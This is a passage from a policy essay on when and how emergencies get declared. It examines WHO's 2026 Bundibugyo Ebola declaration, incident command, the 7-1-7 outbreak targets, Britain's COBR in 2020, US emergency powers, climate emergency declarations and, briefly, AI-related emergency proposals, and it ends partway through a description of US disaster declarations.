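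Even the 20 days left out most of the undetected spread. The starting date was soon in doubt, because officials at a briefing on 20 May put the first confirmed death on 20 April, four days before the earliest symptoms in WHO's bulletins. Anaïs Legand, WHO's technical lead for viral haemorrhagic fevers, said at the same briefing that the virus had circulated for "a couple months", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Congo's national laboratory and its partners later compared 139 virus genomes and estimated that the sampled viruses shared an ancestor around mid-March, with a plausible range from February to April. The outbreak may have begun before then, since nobody has samples from the first patients. WHO's Africa director settled on February as the start. The virus seems to have spread for two to three months before anyone identified it.

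The genome analysis also estimated that the outbreak doubled every 11.7 days. At that rate, two months of unseen spread multiplies an outbreak about 35-fold, while waiting two more days for a committee adds about 13%. The doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18 days, and early growth is rarely so smooth, but across that range two months of unseen spread still enlarges the outbreak far more than a two-day wait.

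Some warnings did exist. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four clusters of illness resembling haemorrhagic fever that BEACON, an open surveillance programme, had detected in the region. Nobody has established their cause, so they may have been unrelated to Bundibugyo virus. Akem and Oben found that in Mongbwalu the alert of 5 May came through social media, the official provincial alert followed three days later, and investigators were in the field on 12 May.

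The declaration did prompt other responses. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which promotes a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of such an alarm, began counting the 100 days that same day, according to its *Day Zero* (2026). Congo, Uganda and South Sudan held a high-level coordination meeting in Kampala on 23 May. Several rich countries responded with travel restrictions, against WHO's advice. The 100 days ended on 25 August, and in late November the committee was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

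By 2 December Congo had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, and the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones, the country's health service districts (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The West African epidemic is the only Ebola outbreak to have killed more people. The explosive phase seems to be over. Confirmed cases rose from 125 in late May to 5,794 in late August, then by about 70 a day until mid-November and a little over 60 a day since. That is still a very large number, and the count misses people. In the three weeks to 17 November, WHO recorded 720 deaths, 452 of them outside treatment centres. Rising insecurity is the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Health workers follow up about 80% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%.

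Uganda is a useful comparison because the same declaration covered both countries. Uganda activated its national task force the day before the declaration, with two known cases, both in travellers from Congo, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Hundreds of people were probably already infected in Congo when its declaration came. At its August meeting the committee praised Uganda for bringing the disease under control, with no new cases since 16 July, and called the growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern" (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). But the countries differ in much besides speed. Uganda wasn't fighting the outbreak in a conflict zone, and it was looking for a virus that laboratories had already identified.

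### The missing lower level

Reviewers have repeatedly suggested adding an alert level below the global health emergency to address late declarations. Stocking's panel proposed one in 2015. In January 2020 the Emergency Committee complained that a choice between yes and no was too restrictive and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. The reasoning is that officials will issue a lower-level alert sooner, and on weaker evidence, because its consequences are smaller.

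States considered a version of this, called an "early action alert", when they negotiated the 2024 amendments. They rejected it and adopted the pandemic emergency, a level above the existing global health emergency. A higher level may help to mobilise governments once an outbreak is very bad, but it can't make the first alarm come sooner.

A lower alert level may not have achieved much either. It would need its own criteria and decision, which officials could also put off, and other governments might punish a country under a minor alert much as they do under a major one. In 2026 the obvious time to use it was between the alert of 5 May and the identification of the virus, but response teams set out in those days without it. A formal alert might have got samples to the national laboratory a few days sooner, which would have been useful.

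### Judgement against a simple rule

A fixed rule doesn't have to name a disease, which weakens the case for judgement because that case rests heavily on novelty. *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), which contains WHO's recommendations of 22 May, tells Congo's neighbours to treat a cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency and to investigate within 24 hours. Had that rule applied in Mongbwalu, investigators would have started work there about a week earlier.

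A crude rule for the declaration itself could be to declare an emergency once laboratories confirm a dangerous outbreak in a second country. In 2014 that would have meant declaring one when Liberia confirmed its first Ebola cases, about four months before Chan did. The rule would have led to a declaration five weeks before Tedros's in 2019, 17 days before his for COVID-19 and two days before his in 2026. But it would also have led to declarations for yellow fever in 2016 and for MERS, a coronavirus that spread from the Arabian peninsula to more than two dozen countries. Emergency Committees considered both, MERS ten times, and never advised a declaration. Applying the rule would also require someone to judge whether an outbreak is dangerous. When Thailand confirmed the first COVID-19 case outside China, on 13 January 2020, the Chinese authorities had reported only one death.

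It is also easy to find a rule that fits emergencies whose outcomes are known. A fair test would fix several candidate rules now and apply them to every event WHO has assessed since 2007, including the many that did not become serious, using only what officials knew on each day. It would then count the days gained and the extra false alarms. WHO could run this test, but outsiders currently can't because much of the material is confidential.

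So far, the record favours judgement over a list of named diseases, but it gives much less support to letting the Director-General decide when the committee meets. That freedom accounts for 136 of the 138 days it took to declare West African Ebola an emergency in 2014, and meetings require few resources. WHO could convene the committee by rule and still leave the declaration to judgement, much as Japan does with its earthquake panel. Under the second-country rule, the committee would have met on Ebola in early April 2014. It might still have advised against declaring an emergency, as it did three times over eastern Congo.

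## The case for standing structures instead of declarations

A rule can make an expert committee meet, but the committee can still vote against declaring an emergency. Some people in public health conclude that the debate over declarations focuses on the wrong step, because an earlier one has already failed by the time anyone has reason to declare an emergency. They would rather keep a response structure running all year and set a time limit for each of its tasks.

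Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Independent Panel's review of COVID-19, argued in October 2026 that once officials declare an emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people". The panel had just published a report on mpox, and Cullinan (2026) covered the launch for Health Policy Watch in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*. Mpox had circulated in poor African communities for more than 50 years before it reached 82 countries. After the 2022 declaration, rich countries vaccinated their own people while Congo had no vaccine. Cases there rose in 2023 and a new variant appeared, but according to Els Torreele, who wrote the report, nobody really listened until WHO declared a second emergency in August 2024.

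Mpox also counts against Clark's argument, because few people acted on the warning signs of 2023 and the declaration did mobilise resources. Torreele accepts that someone must still announce when an outbreak is out of control, and objects mainly to doing it so late. She and Clark want more spending on primary care and on local people who can spot and report disease. Other supporters of standing structures focus on the response itself, and have borrowed much of their method from firefighters.

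### Incident command

In autumn 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Fire crews from different agencies used different radio frequencies, job titles and chains of command. Congress funded a programme to fix this, FIRESCOPE, which developed incident command.

The first qualified responder on the scene takes command without needing a declaration, even if that person is a junior officer with one fire engine. The commander holds every job until there is a reason to hand one over. If the fire grows, the commander appoints someone to run operations, then perhaps others for planning, logistics and finance, and leaves unneeded jobs unfilled. A better-qualified officer who arrives later can take over after a briefing, and the crews learn who is in charge and from what time.

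Each supervisor directs between three and seven people, ideally five. This number is called the span of control. A commander with a span of five can direct five people alone, 25 through one layer of supervisors and 125 through two. A fire that needs five times as many crews therefore needs only one more layer, and most people keep the boss they already had. As the fire dies down, the commander removes the extra layers.

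The US government made incident command the national standard for all kinds of emergency in 2004. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined nine disasters to which the government had sent urban search and rescue teams. It found that the system works best when its users already belong to one community and the task is routine for them, and less well when strangers and new groups have to improvise together, as they do in most large disasters. The researchers expected that the attempt to make the system universal would fall short.

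Their evidence comes from one kind of team, but later work supports the same conclusion. Bailey (2016), in *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks*, reported that the system's effectiveness was still debated and its use inconsistent. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* traces a loss of function to the system's success. Its designers built it for severe fires, but firefighters mostly used it on routine ones, and skills such as long-range planning declined. The loss of long-range planning is worrying because the commander in a fast-growing emergency needs to know how big it will be next week.

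### Severity levels in software

Software companies have a similar structure for failures of their own systems, and they have made it very easy to trigger. PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, publishes a version of its rules in *Severity Levels*. The document defines five levels, and an incident's level determines who gets called.

| Level | Typical event | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical failure for many customers, or a leak of their data | An incident commander and response team; staff also liaise with executives and notify the public |
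| SEV-2 | Many customers cannot use the product properly | An incident commander and response team |
| SEV-3 | Partial failure that could get worse | The team that owns the service, by urgent alert |
| SEV-4 | Slow performance or one failed machine | The same team, by low-urgency alert |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | The owner of the affected system, by ticket |

PagerDuty recommends measured thresholds for these levels, such as the percentage of users affected. But its definition of SEV-2 also covers any event that an employee thinks needs an incident response, so one person can start the full process without anyone's agreement. If staff can't tell which of two levels applies, they must assume the higher one and leave any argument about it for the review afterwards. *Severity levels*, a manual from the company Batida, tells staff to start high and downgrade as they learn more.

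This arrangement reverses the usual burden. WHO officials in 2014 worried that merely convening a committee would look hostile to the countries concerned, whereas an engineer who raises a false alarm wastes an hour of some colleagues' time. The rule probably works because a false alarm does so little harm, but that advantage shrinks at the top of the scale, where a high rating means telling executives and the public. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean* also warns that judging severity during an incident isn't always straightforward. A severity rating is still a kind of declaration, but software companies have made theirs small, frequent and easy to reverse.

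### A clock on each step

Outbreak responders already have incident command, and the 7-1-7 target adds time limits. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, proposed the target with colleagues in 2021. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*, they were reacting to assessments that checked whether a country had a laboratory rather than how quickly it had detected its last outbreak. By 2024–25, more than 90 countries were using or piloting the target.

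Uganda's response to Bundibugyo virus in May 2026 shows how officials apply it. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the dates of that response.

| Date | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | The earliest known infected traveller crosses from Congo | Emergence |
| 11 May | A 59-year-old Congolese man seeks care at a private hospital in Kampala | Detection clock still running |
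| 14 May | The man dies, and a community leader alerts the head of the health services | Detection after 6 days (target 7); notification the same day (target 1) |
| 15 May | A laboratory confirms the virus, the health ministry declares an outbreak, and the head of the health services names an incident commander within three hours | Response clock running |
| 16 May | Staff complete the last of the seven early response actions | Response after 2 days (target 7) |

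Uganda took eight of the 15 days the target allows. It finished its first actions the day before WHO declared a global health emergency, so the international declaration can't have prompted them. By 8 July it had confirmed 20 cases, only five of them acquired inside the country. But Uganda did make a national declaration, which the reviewers list among the things that helped, so here a standing structure worked alongside a declaration.

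The detection result also depends on the starting point used. The reviewers counted from when the virus entered Uganda. The 7-1-7 Alliance's definition would count from the first known symptoms in Congo, on 24 April, which would make Uganda's detection lag 20 days. The reviewers' choice is reasonable, since Ugandan clinics can't detect a patient who hasn't entered the country. But under it, a country can meet the detection target while an outbreak spreads undetected next door, and the reviewers named poor cross-border data sharing as one of the main problems.

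The review has other weaknesses. It relied on a workshop held eight weeks after the outbreak began, where 74 people, half of them from the health ministry, assessed a response that many of them had worked on. They still identified faults, such as aid agencies working outside the command structure and doctors who didn't suspect Ebola because few patients were bleeding. Uganda also had an 84-bed treatment unit, trained teams and stockpiles, built up over nearly two decades of similar outbreaks. Kayiwa and colleagues caution that countries without these may manage only part of what Uganda did.

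### How often countries meet the target

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) was the first assessment of the target across several countries. Officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda chose 41 serious health events from 2018 to 2022, worked out the dates from old reports and checked them in one-day workshops. They also listed what had slowed each step. Bochner and several colleagues worked for Resolve to Save Lives, the organisation that promotes the target.

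Only 11 of the 41 events met all three parts. In 80% of the 41 events, someone had begun to respond within a day of notification, but fewer than half had all the early actions finished within seven days. The delays came after the response began, in getting money, laboratory results and supplies to the right place. About 60% of the obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, where the most common obstacle was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. Only 7% were at the national level, where ministers act and governments issue declarations.

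Two newer studies have larger samples, and both cover events from January 2024 to June 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers Thailand, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) covers Liberia.

| Study | Events | Detected within 7 days | Notified within 1 day | Response complete within 7 days | All three |
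|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |

The last column isn't evidence of progress, because the countries and diseases differ, the 41 early events weren't a random sample, and mpox alone made up 61% of Liberia's events. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) adds studies from Cambodia, South Sudan and Zambia, for a total of 1,680 outbreaks, but about 85% of those are Thai. Missing dates are also a problem. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that officials in South Sudan applied the target to nine outbreaks from before they adopted it and had complete dates for only two, compared with seven of the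 nine outbreaks after adoption. That is a real improvement in record-keeping, but it doesn't show that responses became faster.

*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter limits to 83 outbreaks in WHO's African region in 2024. About 40% met the limit of under three days for detection, and 59% met the two-day limit for starting a response. The paper counts an outbreak as detected when the first patient reaches a clinic, whether or not anyone there recognises the disease, so even 40% is a generous estimate of how many were recognised in time.

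The differences between diseases are more informative than the averages. Bochner and colleagues found that responders completed the early actions in a median of three days for haemorrhagic fevers and 31 days for diseases with a vaccine, like measles. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* reports a similar pattern in 12 countries, where health authorities detected and reported outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease quickly but met the seven-day response target in only 39% of them. In Thailand, staff responded on time to 99% of events involving the diseases that the law classes as dangerous. Health services know how to respond to measles, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. It exists partly because a vaccination campaign takes longer to organise than an isolation ward. The rest may be that people act faster when a disease frightens them than when they only have a deadline to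 meet.

Collections of success stories can't show how much the target helps. Global Health NOW (2026) presents eleven countries that used it to stop outbreaks early, drawn from the report series "Epidemics That Didn't Happen", but these cases were chosen because they had gone well. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Implementation Review Report* (2025) is more cautious and concludes that success depends heavily on political and technical leadership at several levels of government. Liberian staff likewise rated leadership as the most important factor. If that is right, the speed of a standing structure is limited by how quickly its leaders act.

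### Britain's crisis committee in early 2020

Britain already had a standing structure, COBR, when COVID-19 appeared, and it met before WHO declared an emergency. COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, is the committee ministers use in a crisis. It has no fixed membership, and the prime minister or another minister can chair it.

The health department asked for a COBR meeting on about 21 January 2020. Mark Sedwill, then Britain's most senior civil servant, delayed it for two days because he suspected that the department wanted to attract attention, according to The Independent's report of his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired the meeting on 24 January. The minutes, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Novel Coronavirus Outbreak (M) (1)* (2023), show that the Foreign Office and the housing ministry sent junior ministers. The committee also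 approved a trigger level and an accompanying list of actions, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

Hancock still chaired the fourth meeting of ministers, on 18 February. Simon Stevens, who ran the health service in England, attended nearly all the early meetings. He said in evidence transcribed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *2 November 2023* (2023) that other senior ministers sometimes sent their deputies when Hancock chaired. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired none of February's meetings, and the full Cabinet didn't meet during the school holiday that month, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Johnson first chaired the committee on 2 March, 38 days after it first met, and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

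The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that all four UK governments did "too little, too late". It blames scarce testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared. In a statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February a lost month and said that the crisis had "required leadership from the very top".

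The inquiry's best-known figure comes from modelling, which suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Johnson had already been chairing COBR for two weeks by that earlier date, so those deaths can't be attributed to his absence in February. The effect of his absence is harder to estimate. The inquiry thinks that milder restrictions, introduced sooner, might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, and February was the time to prepare them. But decisions were still slow after he began chairing COBR.

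Johnson's defenders said at the time that a health secretary normally chairs COBR in a health crisis, and they were right. Under the government's 2010 manual, the minister responsible for the subject would usually lead in a "serious" emergency, and the prime minister in a "catastrophic" one. Bringing in the prime minister therefore depended on someone judging the emergency catastrophic. That judgement is effectively a declaration, and officials can delay it like any other. WHO's actual declaration, on 30 January, didn't bring Johnson to COBR either.

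The UK Covid-19 Inquiry still wants COBR to lead the first response to a future pandemic. Its report *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends a written plan for how the governments will move from COBR to longer-term arrangements. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports two further recommendations, for a central taskforce in each nation and for invitations to the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These would make it clearer who runs what, but a rule that the prime minister must attend by a fixed day or give written reasons for not doing so would address what happened in February 2020 more directly.

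### Testing structures without declarations

Supporters of standing structures need to show that responders act as fast and stop as many outbreaks without an emergency declaration as with one. The best existing evidence is limited. Bochner and colleagues cite a study from Nigeria, where a standing fund for outbreak investigations cut the median response time from six days to two. The money was already available, so nobody had to declare an emergency to release it.

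A larger test would cost little, since health ministries already record the dates. They could add the date of any declaration to the 7-1-7 form, and researchers could check how many response actions were complete before it and whether outbreaks of the same disease grew larger without one. If staff and money regularly moved only after a declaration, as with mpox in 2024, the case for doing without declarations would be weak. Researchers would also have to count illness and deaths, because a country could meet every target without saving lives if faster responses don't reduce deaths. Bochner and colleagues left the link between speed and deaths for later work.

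Thailand may already have the data to test whether the 7-1-7 target itself makes people act faster. One of its 13 health regions adopted 7-1-7 in January 2024, a year before the others, and officials have since recorded dates for events in every region going back to that month. If so, the early region should have been faster than the others in 2024, and the others should have started to catch up in 2025. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because the early region volunteered and has refugee camps along the border with Myanmar.

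None of this would test how quickly the most senior decision-makers convene. One of the seven early actions is to establish a coordination mechanism, and Britain could have counted that as done on 24 January 2020, days before it confirmed its first case. A target for cabinets would have to measure the time until someone who can order the costly measures joins the meeting.

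## The case against emergency declarations

Supporters of standing structures mostly think that declarations come too late. Other critics object to declarations themselves, arguing that some give officials powers when there is no emergency, while others grant no powers and change little.

### Powers without an emergency

The United States has the best-documented record of misuse. In 1973 President Richard Nixon threatened to use a forgotten Civil War-era law to pay for military operations in Cambodia without Congress's approval. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025) recounts how a Senate committee then searched for similar laws and found more than 470 emergency powers. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control their use.

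Under the Act, the president can use powers in other laws after publishing a declaration. Neither the Act nor most of those laws define an emergency. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 provisions that a president can use with a declaration alone. Congress included checks, but they have worked badly.

| Check | What Congress intended in 1976 | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
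| Vote to end an emergency | A majority of both chambers is enough, without the president's signature | Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers |
| Expiry | An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it | Presidents renew most emergencies every year by publishing a short notice |
| Regular review | Congress considers every six months whether to end each emergency | Congress has almost never done so |

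In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end an emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and they could not override the veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Joe Biden signed the resolution.

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies by late June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). The renewal dates on that list indicate that at least 47 were still in force, with a median age of 11 years. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, so the country has been in a state of emergency continuously for decades (Little, 2025). In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency over the attacks of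 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026).

These totals make the abuse look more widespread than it is. Nearly all the emergencies in force rest on one law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents use mainly for sanctions. Casey, Rennack and Elsea's report for Congress, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024, later updated), counted 46 such emergencies still in force in September 2025. Congress has often told presidents to use this law. Calling a sanctions programme an emergency for 20 years is a misuse of the word, but Congress could probably have passed most of these programmes as ordinary legislation.

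Domestic uses are harder to defend. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration obstructed wind farms. Diamond, who works for an environmental law centre, thinks the real aim was to get round environmental law. He has a strong case, since a government facing an electricity shortage would not normally block new supplies.

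Emergency declarations have also become more frequent. Presidents from Ronald Reagan to Biden declared about seven per four-year term, and Trump declared that many in his first month back, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review (2025). He declared another in August 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). He had declared an emergency on the same subject in 2020, which seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it.

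Critics on the right and the left agree on much of this. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many emergency powers "near-blank checks" in a chapter described in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Neil Gorsuch, a conservative Supreme Court justice, deplored a situation in which "everything is an emergency" in a speech discussed in Somin's *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* (2026).

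### What the courts decided

American courts often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists, because they regard that as a political question. They are more willing to decide whether the law allows what the president did. On 2 April 2025 Trump declared the trade deficit an emergency and imposed tariffs on most of the world. At a hearing that July, the government argued that the law limited him by requiring an unusual threat, but that no court could examine whether the threat existed. One judge asked how the law's requirements could be limits if courts could not review them.

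The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, because the 1977 law did not authorise them. The ruling came more than ten months after the declaration and left the emergency itself in force. Trump renewed it on 24 March.

Judges examined the facts more closely when the law set a factual test. In May 2025 Fernando Rodriguez, a judge Trump had appointed, ruled that a Venezuelan gang's presence was not the "invasion" that an old wartime deportation law requires. Another Trump appointee blocked the president from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that his assessment of conditions there was "untethered to facts". By contrast, one of the powers Trump used under the energy emergency requires only a declared national emergency, so a court has almost nothing to check. A written test therefore tells officials when to act and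 also gives judges grounds to stop them.

### Evidence from other countries

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared deaths from natural disasters across countries, adjusting for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, and the effect was larger where an emergency was easier to declare. The economists had not expected this result, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

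This startling result is only a correlation. Countries with weak administrations may both concentrate power in the executive and handle floods badly, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of weak administration from that of executive power. The result also applies less directly to the United States, where the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress rather than the constitution, as Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*.

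Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier study, *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), found that after terrorist attacks, governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, probably because they expected it to be unpopular. Those that did declare one generally became more repressive. This suggests that the timing of a declaration depends partly on what the person making it stands to gain or lose. WHO's Director-General gains few powers from a declaration and may anger governments, and several of WHO's declarations have come late. A US president gains powers and risks little, and presidents declare emergencies readily. This contrast is consistent with incentives affecting the decision, though the two offices differ in many other ways.

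### Whether courts can contain emergency measures

Law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos accept that governments abuse emergency powers, but argue that lasting reforms made under those powers are sometimes legitimate. Courts traditionally ask whether an emergency measure is necessary and proportionate to restoring normal life. A measure meant to change normal life permanently cannot pass that test. Chachko and Linos propose that courts instead ask whether the measure has broad support across party lines and whether it burdens vulnerable groups, even indirectly. They would keep the existing requirement for an expiry date.

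Schmidt and Kimbrell attack the proposal in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, on behalf of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group. They argue that fear in a crisis produces agreement and silences opponents, so a court would be measuring a temporary mood. They also dispute the one American example that passes the test, George W. Bush's rescue of carmakers in 2008. Bush, President-elect Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders in Congress supported it, but Bush's party leaders objected, and the Senate had already voted down a bill to do the same thing. They add that Congress can pass a law if it agrees.

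Chachko and Linos reply in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that their test does not favour one party, since Biden's student loan relief and Trump's border wall both fail it. They add that they designed it for stable democracies with strong courts, where the ban on discrimination and the expiry date guard against agreement produced by fear.

Schmidt and Kimbrell have the stronger argument about the carmakers, because a Senate vote is better evidence of what legislators will support than their leaders' statements. It is also unclear how an expiry date can restrain a measure meant to make lasting change. Chachko and Linos are right that governments will keep doing this, and that courts need some way to sort the cases. But both sides say little about speed. The tariff case shows that a government can use a contested power for most of a year even if it eventually loses.

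### The worry about AI

The same objection now comes up over AI. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Frazier does take the possibility of an AI emergency seriously, and his earlier paper, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), examined how state governments would keep functioning after one.

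Frazier's warning conflicts with the case for acting on forecasts, which depends on moving before the harm arrives. In the earlier example of the cost-loss rule, a response costing $1 million averted $5 million of harm, so acting was justified above a probability of 20%. If the declaration also brings $2 million of expected harm, from powers that officials misuse or never give up, the cost of acting rises to $3 million and the break-even probability rises to 60%. Most of that extra cost disappears if the early step is only a meeting, with no new powers. The warning is therefore a good reason to separate the decision to meet from the grant of powers, but a much weaker reason to delay the meeting.

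### Declarations without powers

A declaration that confers no powers is hard to abuse, but it may also achieve nothing. The climate emergency declarations of 2019 are the largest test of this. Darebin, a suburban council in Melbourne, made the first in December 2016. Bristol followed in November 2018, and on 1 May 2019 Britain's House of Commons passed an opposition motion declaring an emergency. Canada's House of Commons declared one in June and the European Parliament in November. By the end of 2019 campaigners had counted more than 1,200 jurisdictions, most of them local councils, and the total later passed 2,300 in about 40 countries.

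Most of the declarations were not legally binding. The British motion, which had no legal force, called for tougher emissions targets and asked the government for proposals on nature and waste within six months. The European Parliament's resolution urged the European Commission to align its proposals with limiting warming to 1.5°C. In Canada, the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline the day after parliament's vote. Some local declarations were more specific. Bristol's set a 2030 target for carbon neutrality and asked for a report within six months. The mayor published an action plan the following July.

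The evidence on what followed declarations is better for plans than for budgets or emissions. Trained volunteers for Climate Emergency UK, a campaign group, scored the written climate plans of all British councils, and the group reported in 2022 that about one council in five had no plan. Roughly three-quarters had declared an emergency by then. The exercise doesn't show how many councils would have written a plan anyway, and it didn't assess what they had done. Candice Howarth, Matthew Lane and Sam Fankhauser described a gap between rhetoric and action in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (2021).

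Changes in emissions would be a stricter test of declarations. The British government publishes emissions estimates for every council area going back to 2005, so researchers could compare areas where councils declared early with those where they declared late or never. Keener councils probably declared first, so the comparison would need to account for how fast emissions were already falling. Even an effective council might barely change the figures, because the government's climate advisers estimate that councils directly control only 2–5% of local emissions.

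Supporters reply that a symbolic act can set the agenda. Britain made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target in June 2019, eight weeks after the Commons vote. But ministers had asked their advisers about such a target in October 2018, and the advisers published their recommendation the day after the vote. The motion therefore can't have started the process, though it may have made it easier to pass the law quickly.

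Senator Bernie Sanders's speech on AI raises the same issue. On 2 December 2026 he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quoted him as saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reported that only the president can declare a national emergency with legal effect, and that no vote followed. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since going to committee in September.

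The speech may still matter, because the Democrats won both chambers in November and Sanders is due to chair a Senate committee that can hold hearings. Curi (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. But if Congress acts, it will be hard to credit the speech, since voters had already approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. In 2010 Sanders became famous for speaking for more than eight hours against a tax deal, but the deal still became law a week later.

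### Expiry dates and votes

The National Emergencies Act has had an expiry date, the usual remedy for abuse, since 1976, but it fails because the president can renew an emergency just by issuing a notice. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Braver and Somin also want short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

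This remedy wouldn't slow the first response, because the president could still act at once and Congress would vote later. A deadlocked Congress could let the powers lapse during a real emergency, but that risk seems acceptable given how broad they are, particularly if the law lets the most urgent measures run a little longer. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, thinks Congress now has an opportunity to begin constraining these powers. However, Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill, and overriding the veto would take many Republican votes.

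The four views differ on several questions that evidence could help settle. Advocates of fixed triggers blame delay largely on hesitant officials, while advocates of standing structures put more blame on slow detection and supply. A false alarm does very little harm in software engineering, but critics of emergency powers fear that the powers it releases will last for decades. Measured thresholds leave less room for hesitation and abuse, but defenders of official judgement doubt that anyone can choose the right measure before a new kind of event. It is also uncertain whether convening people leads them to decide anything. Britain's crisis committee met repeatedly in early 2020, and the government still acted late.

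## Do officials declare late because they lack information or because they lack the will?

Late declarations are commonly explained in two ways. Officials may not have known how serious the event was, or they may have known and held back because declaring an emergency would have drawbacks for them. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Better surveillance won't make an official act sooner if they are already well informed, and a deadline for deciding won't help if nobody has detected the event.

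Researchers can test the two explanations by comparing cases where officials had the same information but different stakes. If officials take longer to declare when they have more to lose by declaring, missing information can't be the whole reason for the delay. US disaster declarations suit this comparison because there are thousands of them, governments record the dates of the request and the decision, and inspectors have usually measured the damage by the time a governor makes the request.

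### From the storm to the president's decision

The Stafford Act of 1988 governs federal help after disasters. FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes the usual steps for a major disaster declaration:

1. The state asks FEMA for a joint damage assessment, and federal, state and local officials inspect homes, roads and public buildings together.
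2. The governor sends the president a request, normally within 30 days of the disaster. It must show that an effective response is beyond the means of the state and its local governments, and the governor must promise to pay the state's share of the cost.
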